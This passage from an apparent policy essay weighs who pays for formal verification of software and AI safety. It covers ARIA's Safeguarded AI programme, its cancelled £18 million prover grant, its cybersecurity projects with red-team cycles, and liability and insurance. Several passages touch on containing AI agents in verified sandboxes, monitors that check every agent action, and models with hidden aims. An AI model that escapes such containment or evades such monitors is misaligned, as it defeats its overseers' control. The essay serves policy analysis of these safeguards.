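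These cases probably make proof look like a better purchase than it usually is, because companies rarely publish papers about projects they abandoned. Several of the accounts also come from people who sell verification or the product it protects. Still, Intel kept extending its use of proof for more than a decade while competing on price and speed, which is hard to explain if proof was a waste of money.

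Laboratories sometimes give proofs away. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Google doesn't own Signal, but it published the Lean code for anyone to use. Anthropic and Theorem have similarly given away proofs about open-source libraries.

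Such projects are good advertisements for a laboratory's models, so they may continue without grants. But the laboratory chooses the target, and a famous app makes a better demonstration than a water company's control software. The laboratory also has less to gain from updating an old proof than from announcing a new one.

### Verified software that few people adopted

Some verified software has had few users even when it was free. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on security policy, gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but most people kept using the unverified OpenSSL. The two have different interfaces, so switching would mean rewriting the programs that use OpenSSL. The verified compiler CompCert and the seL4 microkernel also have only a few uses, mostly in safety-critical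 systems. Programs compiled with CompCert can run more slowly because it lacks some optimisations that other compilers use but nobody has verified.

A lack of tools held back other projects. Banks and governments still depend on COBOL, an old programming language that exists in many incompatible versions. In the 1990s researchers tried to give it a formal semantics, but reported covering only 40 percent of it. The multicore version of seL4 is still unverified because people lack good methods for reasoning about programs that run at the same time.

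Cost was probably the largest obstacle. The essay cites limited evidence that proof effort grows with the square of a program's size. The seL4 team thought it could do its 10,000 lines again in 8 person-years. Linux has about 40 million lines, or 4,000 times as many, so by this rule it would take

$$8 \times 4{,}000^2 = 128 \text{ million person-years}$$

The estimate is a very long extrapolation from one project. It is also for verifying the whole program, although engineers can verify just one component.

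The essay predicted that, without a major effort, AI would speed up verification by a factor of 3 to 10 over the next few years. The no-crash proofs of October 2026 suggest this estimate was too low, at least for simple properties.

Cheaper proofs alone will not get verified code adopted. AI can rewrite a verified library to match an existing interface, but operators of critical infrastructure are often slow to install even urgent security patches. The essay points out that OpenSSL's maintainers would bear most of the cost of verifying it, and would have to keep the verified code up to date even if the proof were free. A grant should therefore pay for installation too, as with AI-written patches.

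### Could auditors, courts or insurers create buyers?

Frontier AI companies may soon have to show more evidence to outsiders. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps carry out a voluntary accord with the White House. The reported commitments do not include formal proof.

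If the January standards require a company to show that every action of its AI agents passes through a monitor, a proof could be the cheapest evidence over many software updates, as it was for Airbus. Companies will not need a proof if the standards require only a written policy and an annual test. Companies will hire their own auditors, so an auditor who asks for difficult evidence risks losing the client. The standards could reduce this problem by stating which evidence auditors must see.

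Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As reported, none of the main provisions would require formal proof.

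Liability could still create demand for proof by raising *σ*. In the bank example, raising the bank's share of the loss from a tenth to a half made the proof worth buying. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth £100 billion caused £1 trillion of damage, its share could be at most a tenth, whatever the law said. Victims would also have to show that the model caused the harm, which may be difficult if an agent acted through many other programs.

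Liability encourages developers to buy whatever most cheaply lowers the damages they expect to pay. For a sandbox, that might be a proof. No useful proof exists that a large model has no hidden aims, so developers would spend the money on tests, monitoring and lawyers. To encourage proofs where they are possible, lawmakers could give companies partial protection from lawsuits in return for a published proof of a stated property. Companies might then prove only the weakest property that earned the protection.

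An insurer could offer a lower premium for proof if it can estimate how much the proof reduces claims. This looks feasible for smart contracts because thefts are public and the requirements are short. A frontier model is much harder to insure because there have been few comparable disasters to learn from, and one flaw could affect every customer at once, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. Insurers may limit what they will pay for such a risk or refuse to cover it, again leaving outsiders to bear the loss. Insurance is therefore most likely to create demand for proof where companies already have good reasons to buy it.

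### What needs a rule and what needs a grant

Companies pay for specifications, world models and assurance, along with proofs, when the system is their own, a failure would cost them a lot and the requirement is fairly short. The claim that few buyers pay for the first three is therefore too broad. Cloud isolation, access control and chip arithmetic meet these conditions. Smart contracts that hold a lot of money probably do too, although the evidence so far comes from one customer.

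Private buyers rarely pay for evidence that a product won't hurt third parties unless regulators require it. Aviation regulators require it, but frontier AI does not yet have a rule that counts proof toward compliance. The containment of AI agents is the best candidate for neglected proof work, because engineers can specify much of what a sandbox should do, and the people at risk are mostly not the developer's customers.

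Specifications for shared code, help with adopting verified libraries and auditable models of power grids benefit so many people that no single beneficiary will pay the full cost. No company has a commercial reason to settle how much risk of harm from an AI system the public should accept, and the public might not trust a company's answer. Foundations and governments have to pay for this work, unless a laboratory decides that giving it away is good publicity.

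## What safety funding adds: the ARIA programme and the case for and against more

A grant can be wasted even on work that no company has a reason to fund, because another funder may be about to support the same work or better AI may soon make it cheap. The British agency ARIA faced this problem with Safeguarded AI, its £59 million programme for provable safety. In 2025 it cancelled an £18 million grant for a team that would have built AI for proofs, and by May 2026 it had replaced one of the programme's original goals.

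### What would have happened anyway

A grant's additionality depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a funder could pay £5 million for a tool that would be worth £2 million a year for ten years (invented numbers). Let *p* be the probability that a company would otherwise supply an equally good tool one year later. The grant then adds one year of benefit with probability *p*, and ten years with probability 1 − *p*. In millions of pounds, it adds on average

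$$A = 2p + 20(1-p)$$

If *p* is 0.5, the grant adds £11 million and is a good use of money. If *p* is 0.9, it adds only £3.8 million, less than it costs. More than half of that £3.8 million comes from the one-in-ten chance that no company ever supplies the tool.

ARIA has a similar test. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that an ARIA programme should seek a capability that is unlikely to come about without the agency. This is hard to check because once a funder has made a grant, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so a cancelled grant is useful evidence.

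### The team that ARIA did not fund

The original plan, from early 2024, had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would develop a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning team would train AI systems to use it. Other teams would then apply the results in industry through a "gatekeeper", which would allow an AI system's decisions only if they came with a guarantee. ARIA hoped this would help build international agreement that nobody should deploy powerful AI without one.

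ARIA planned to award an £18 million grant to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part of the programme, with applications due on 1 October 2025. It had already paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals.

David Dalrymple, who ran the programme at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why it stopped the selection. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable to him, since many of the abilities it was supposed to develop would soon arrive "by default". He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. It hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could cancel so late until its chief technology officer suggested it.

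His forecast has held up well. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published their proofs about 123 software libraries. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the best models of late 2025 as a step change in formal proof. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, used AI to complete a sizeable proof in Lean without having worked in Lean before. A new organisation would have spent much of its first year recruiting. It would also have been small, since £18 million, even at $1.50 to the pound, is less than 5 percent of the $559 million that Axiom and Harmonic raised.

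The cancellation isn't clear evidence, though, because ARIA might have stopped even if provers had been improving slowly, if none of the applicants was good enough. Dougherty, the newsletter writer, agreed that frontier models would probably learn the skills anyway but was surprised that ARIA hadn't expected this from the start. Dougherty also speculated that ARIA was worried about giving so much money to a new organisation and keeping that organisation's incentives right.

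The team would also have trained AI to use ARIA's own language, which researchers are still developing. Today's provers learned Lean partly from a large library of human work. Nobody knows yet how well provers will handle a new language with few examples.

### What the tools are supposed to do

The £18 million went to what ARIA calls tooling. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, describes four strands of it.

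The theory strand should produce a language that can describe very different systems together. A power grid needs this because its frequency changes continuously, its control software runs in separate steps and its demand is uncertain. Engineers can model each of these, but they have no common foundation for doing so. According to ARIA, the result should be a single definition about as long as a dissertation. ARIA's most ambitious goal is something like the relational model of 1970, the theory that led to the database language SQL. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed by September 2026.

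The infrastructure strand should produce a database in which many AI agents can work on the same models and proofs at once. People usually keep proofs in text files, so an error may go unnoticed until someone next compiles the project. ARIA's database could reject any change that came without a proof. Suppose an agent lowers the batteries' limit from 250 to 200 megawatts while tidying up the grid model from the earlier example. The theorem about frequency requires the full 250 megawatts, so the agent couldn't supply a proof, and the database would reject the change before other agents built on it. The database would also recheck only what a change affects, a feature Lean's developers want for Lean too.

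Researchers in a separate strand design interfaces that show people which decisions they need to make and which assumptions to examine. The last strand, on sociotechnical integration, includes the research on acceptable risk and the more practical problem of how one organisation can rely on another's proof. A regulator needs to know that the proof applies to the version of the product on sale. A company may want to show that a proof is valid without revealing its code, and cryptography might make that possible.

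ARIA had already offered £14.2 million for infrastructure and interfaces in early 2025, according to the funding notice *ARIA*, from Innovate UK Business Connect. The £18 million from the cancelled grant would be a very large increase, but the real increase may have been smaller because some of the announced sums probably overlap or went unspent. Together with the £3.4 million for sociotechnical research and the £22 million that ARIA later gave to cybersecurity, the two sums add up to £57.6 million. That would leave only £1.4 million of the programme's budget for 22 theory projects and the first round of applications.

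Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the tools too, because they want hard new tasks to train on and a proof checker gives them a reward that is difficult to cheat. ARIA will release its tools and examples, such as a verified firewall, as open source so that companies can train models on them. The next generation of models will then be better at using the tools. If this works, a small public grant could direct some of the companies' much larger spending towards proofs that matter for safety. But the same examples would help companies build generally more capable models, which a funder who thinks AI is advancing too fast should count as a drawback.

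### Eight projects in cybersecurity

The programme's new applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also funds Donaldson's own project, Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL to build verified software for running large language models.

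ARIA is encouraged by HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that HACMS produced verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now heads ARIA.

In its call for proposals, ARIA sets out eight-week cycles for the projects. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent red team, which can watch the whole process, then attacks the component for a week. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose their next target. The attackers can exploit missing requirements and false assumptions, which a kernel can't check for.

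A team that started on 1 September 2026 has time for eight cycles before the projects end in November 2027. ARIA suggested budgeting up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or up to £1.6 million in all. The average project receives £2.75 million and each team has only two to four people, so more than half of an average grant could go on computing. ARIA cancelled its own effort to develop AI for proofs, and much of the computing money will probably pay for the use of commercial AI models.

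The whole programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann lists maintaining its open-source tools after that as an unsolved problem. Maintenance can be expensive. According to Donaldson, when the seL4 team added one feature to their verified kernel, re-verifying it took about a person-year. AI would make this much faster today, but someone would still have to pay for the computing and check that the new specification is right.

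### Was the change of course right?

ARIA's decision supports the argument that safety funding for provers is redundant. The agency badly wanted better provers but concluded that it didn't need to pay for them, and so far it has been right.

ARIA's decision suggests the opposite about tooling. The people who cancelled the grant had great faith in commercial provers and therefore thought the tools had become more valuable, as one would expect if tools and provers are complements. But ARIA had designed the programme around these tools and was moving money within a fixed budget, so it wasn't comparing tooling with everything else that £18 million could buy.

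ARIA's tools may also turn out to be redundant. Prove2Me, the platform behind the Fermat proof, already does some of the same work. The eight cybersecurity projects will test this well, because Ammann invited their teams to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". If the teams choose ARIA's tools over Lean and the commercial alternatives, the tools add something. Otherwise, the reasoning that ended the machine-learning grant probably applied to software tools as well. The test is weaker evidence about models of grids or factories, where the best evidence would be an engineering company adopting ARIA's language without a grant.

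The move into cybersecurity is harder to defend on grounds of neglect. ARIA had funded nine teams to develop guarantees for AI in safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA is letting these projects finish but has dropped the planned second round.

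ARIA gives two main reasons. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient to AI without a gatekeeper. ARIA had also assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it now considers that assumption false. Dalrymple adds that results come much faster in information technology than in physical industries, which matters if AI will change society soon.

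These are good reasons for urgency, but many others also fund security. In October 2026 the British government announced £130 million for AI cyber defence, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. Only part of this sum counts towards *R*, the resources already in the field, because AI cyber defence is much broader than formal proof. Amazon already sells verified isolation between customers, and Anthropic gives away proofs about open-source code. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, so people who work on AI security know about it. By the neglectedness formula, ARIA has moved money from a more neglected field to a less neglected one.

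In the call for proposals, ARIA estimates that a robust defence against purely technical attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. If so, the eight projects would repay their £22 million by providing one part in 45,000 of that value for one year. But this calculation measures how important the problem is, not how much ARIA adds to the solution, since security products that companies already sell would pass the same test.

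ARIA also prefers teams that have a credible route to large-scale use, for instance through a new company, and offers to introduce them to investors. This makes sense because proofs are of little use unless they are deployed, but it may also lead ARIA to favour applicants who could have raised money elsewhere. ARIA could check this by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them do the same work with private money within a year, ARIA's grants add little, whereas the grants matter a great deal if most give up.

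### Dougherty and Hatfield-Dodds on funding

Dougherty's warning that venture capital doesn't produce AI security by default can sound like a complaint that startups care only about mathematics. In fact, Dougherty predicted in the same passage that most of them were seeking publicity through mathematics in 2025 so that they could sell software-checking products in 2026. Axiom and Harmonic have since moved in that direction. Dougherty's point was that even then, people in the field would have to direct the new provers at AI security problems. (Dougherty has a stake in this, having received a grant to promote the use of formal methods for AI security.)

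Zac Hatfield-Dodds appears to take the opposite view in the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and makes three arguments. Even a small language model has far too many weights for anyone to verify usefully. A proof based on a world model still requires someone to show that the world model matches reality, and that time would be better spent examining the threats directly. Verified software is welcome, but it can't replace work on AI safety, since people will keep using machine learning wherever it performs better.

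However, Hatfield-Dodds begins the talk by denying any opposition to formal verification and ends by calling it an important part of a portfolio. Hatfield-Dodds objects to papers that promise too much.

In early 2025 Dougherty replied that all three arguments were sound but gave no reason to abandon the field. A proof about software confines the possible errors to the gap between the specification and the world, which leaves attackers fewer ways in. Dougherty compares proofs to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and wants to stack many of them. Dougherty also asked how the field could be overrated when funders showed so little interest. Dougherty said the main exceptions were ARIA and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with money from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, was not interested. Dougherty thought funders could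 spend more but the field shouldn't complain.

Hatfield-Dodds answered that the talk was aimed at academics thinking of moving into AI safety, and claimed no strong opinion on the overall level of funding. Hatfield-Dodds would generally favour projects that extend existing practice, because they are much more likely to succeed than attempts to build a new paradigm.

So the two hardly disagree about whether to fund formal methods. The more useful question is which projects to choose, and there Hatfield-Dodds's advice favours ARIA's cybersecurity projects over its new modelling language. But companies also prefer to extend existing practice. Suppose a cybersecurity project has a 60 percent chance of success and a 70 percent chance that someone else would have done it anyway. A theory project has a 10 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance that someone else would have done it. With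 these invented numbers, the chances that a grant brings about a success are

$$0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

The cybersecurity project is the better choice unless success in the theory work would be worth about twice as much as success in cybersecurity. Funders can reasonably disagree about that, since a new modelling language could be useful in many fields or in none.

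### Start now or wait for cheaper AI?

According to the redundancy argument, further safety money changes little. This could be true regardless of what other funders do if proofs keep getting cheaper, because the same money will then buy far more in a year or two.

Suppose £1 million pays for one verified component today, and the cost halves every year. The table shows how many component-years of protection the money buys, depending on when the funder spends it and how long the protection will be needed. A component-year is one component in use for one year.

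| When the funder pays | Components | Component-years if needed for the next 4 years | Component-years if needed for the next 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| In 1 year | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| In 2 years | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| In 3 years | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A funder should wait if it has four years, but should not wait a year if it has only 18 months. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann compares AI-assisted hacking to the millennium bug, which caused no disaster because thousands of teams had fixed their software in advance. Ammann notes that this time there is no known date. Omohundro, in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also wants people to solve these problems before they become critical. Neither argument rebuts the case for waiting, because programmers in the 1990s had no reason to expect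 the same repairs to soon cost half as much.

Only some of the work is getting cheaper so quickly. AI will keep lowering the cost of finding proofs, but collecting a year of data on a grid's demand will still take a year, and operators won't install new software immediately just because its proof was cheap. If a specification needs a year of discussion with the people it affects, a funder who waits for cheap proofs before starting the discussion loses that year. It makes sense to fund the slow work now and leave most of the proofs until later.

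ARIA's eight-week cycles could show how far this reasoning holds, because the same teams will verify one component after another for 15 months. ARIA should publish each component's cost and the time between its finished proof and its first real use. If costs fall quickly but the delay stays the same, funders should concentrate on adoption and postpone large spending on proofs. If the delay shrinks too, waiting becomes more attractive for everything except urgent security work.

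### Too little money or too few good projects?

Low spending on provable safety may reflect a lack of projects worth funding. ARIA's experience offers evidence for and against this explanation. Dalrymple expected to reject every applicant for the machine-learning grant. For cybersecurity, the agency planned to fund three to six building teams and one red team with £20 million, and it funded eight projects with £22 million. It evidently found enough good proposals in a field where engineers already know how to verify software. It never opened the second round for physical industries, so nobody knows how many good proposals that round would have attracted.

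Donaldson identifies academic incentives as one reason for low spending. Researchers often demonstrate a verification method on a simplified language, and making it work on real programs then takes a lot of engineering. Universities reward this engineering less than new theory, so researchers who spend years on tools may damage their careers. A field can therefore lack tools even if they would be useful and possible to build, and funders should look for this kind of neglect.

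Two other objections should worry a funder more. Donaldson warns that people working with a proof assistant never know how close they are to finishing. A small lemma may need new machinery that affects every theorem built on it, or a flaw in a definition may make the main result false. Dickson argues that, for physical systems, profitable proofs would already exist if they were practical. AI makes it easier to recover from setbacks in a proof, but a proof based on an inaccurate model of a factory may still not hold for the real factory.

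Reviewers' scores for the proposals just below ARIA's funding line could help show whether more money would produce more good work. It would if those proposals scored almost as highly as the funded ones. A sharp drop in scores below the line would mean that people and ideas are in short supply, and that a larger programme would mostly fund weaker teams. ARIA's rolling cybersecurity call is still open, and ARIA notes that it may make no awards in a given round. Repeated rounds without awards would suggest that good projects have run out, at least in security.

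### Who would do the work?

Money also achieves little if there is nobody to hire. ARIA's eight projects need roughly 16 to 32 people. Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's. He made that guess before AI wrote most such proofs, but if the true number were 300, ARIA would need 5 to 11 percent of those people. Startups with hundreds of millions of dollars want to hire them too, and Dougherty knew several founders who were about to hire more staff. If a grant merely moves a specialist from a startup to a university, or makes the startup hire someone from another safety project, the total number of specialists stays the same.

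People also come back to formal methods, as Donaldson did. Donaldson worked mainly in the field from 2003 to 2015, while colleagues warned that it had little practical influence and one advised anyone who wanted impact to leave. Donaldson turned to fuzzing, which finds bugs in programs with millions of lines, and founded a company that Google bought. Now AI has made large proofs look feasible, and Donaldson has returned with a public grant and industrial experience. The advance in AI seems to have been the main attraction, but without a grant Donaldson might have started another company instead.

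AI may also be easing the shortage, since Donaldson could be productive in Lean almost immediately. The scarce skill may soon be deciding what to prove and judging whether a model is accurate, which takes knowledge of banks, grids or processors as well as logic. Companies that sell verification will train some people to do this for commercial software, but they have less reason to train anyone to write requirements that protect the public.

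People also don't always have to choose. Lorica notes that de Moura works for Amazon while leading the technical development of Lean at a non-profit. Dougherty had heard of at least one new venture that began as a bid for ARIA's cancelled grant and seemed likely to continue without it. If it did, the prospect of the grant drew people into the field even though ARIA never awarded it.

Judging whether startups shrink or enlarge the field would require tracking individual careers. ARIA could record where its team members worked before and where they go after November 2027. If most of them came from existing safety projects, fellowships for newcomers would be a better investment than higher salaries. Departures to startups would matter more if public tools lost their maintainers than if the people who left kept working on those tools.

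### Investing in companies instead of making grants

Some people who care about AI safety invest in companies, as the verification company &Truth says some leaders in the field have done. Unlike a grantmaker, an investor gets the money back if the company succeeds and can spend it again.

But if an investment is profitable, ordinary investors would have wanted it too. If a safety-minded investor puts $1 million into a round that others would have filled, the company has no more money than it would have had otherwise. The investment adds most when other investors think the company will fail or earn too little. In that case the safety-minded investor should also expect to lose money more often, which makes the investment more like a grant.

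Investors can still make a difference in a popular funding round if they change what the company does. They might insist that it publish its specifications, keep its basic libraries open or verify some software for containing AI agents before that software has paying customers. &Truth is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may consider the public's interests as well as the shareholders'. They can therefore take on unprofitable safety work, but they don't have to, and they will find it harder to justify if the company runs short of cash.

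We will learn more from the projects &Truth chooses in its first two years than from its investors' intentions. If it verifies only what customers order, the safety-minded money probably worked like any other venture capital. If it also publishes specifications or proofs that protect people who aren't its customers, it would matter whether those investors asked for them. An investor could make this easy to check by writing the promised public work into the investment terms and publishing them.
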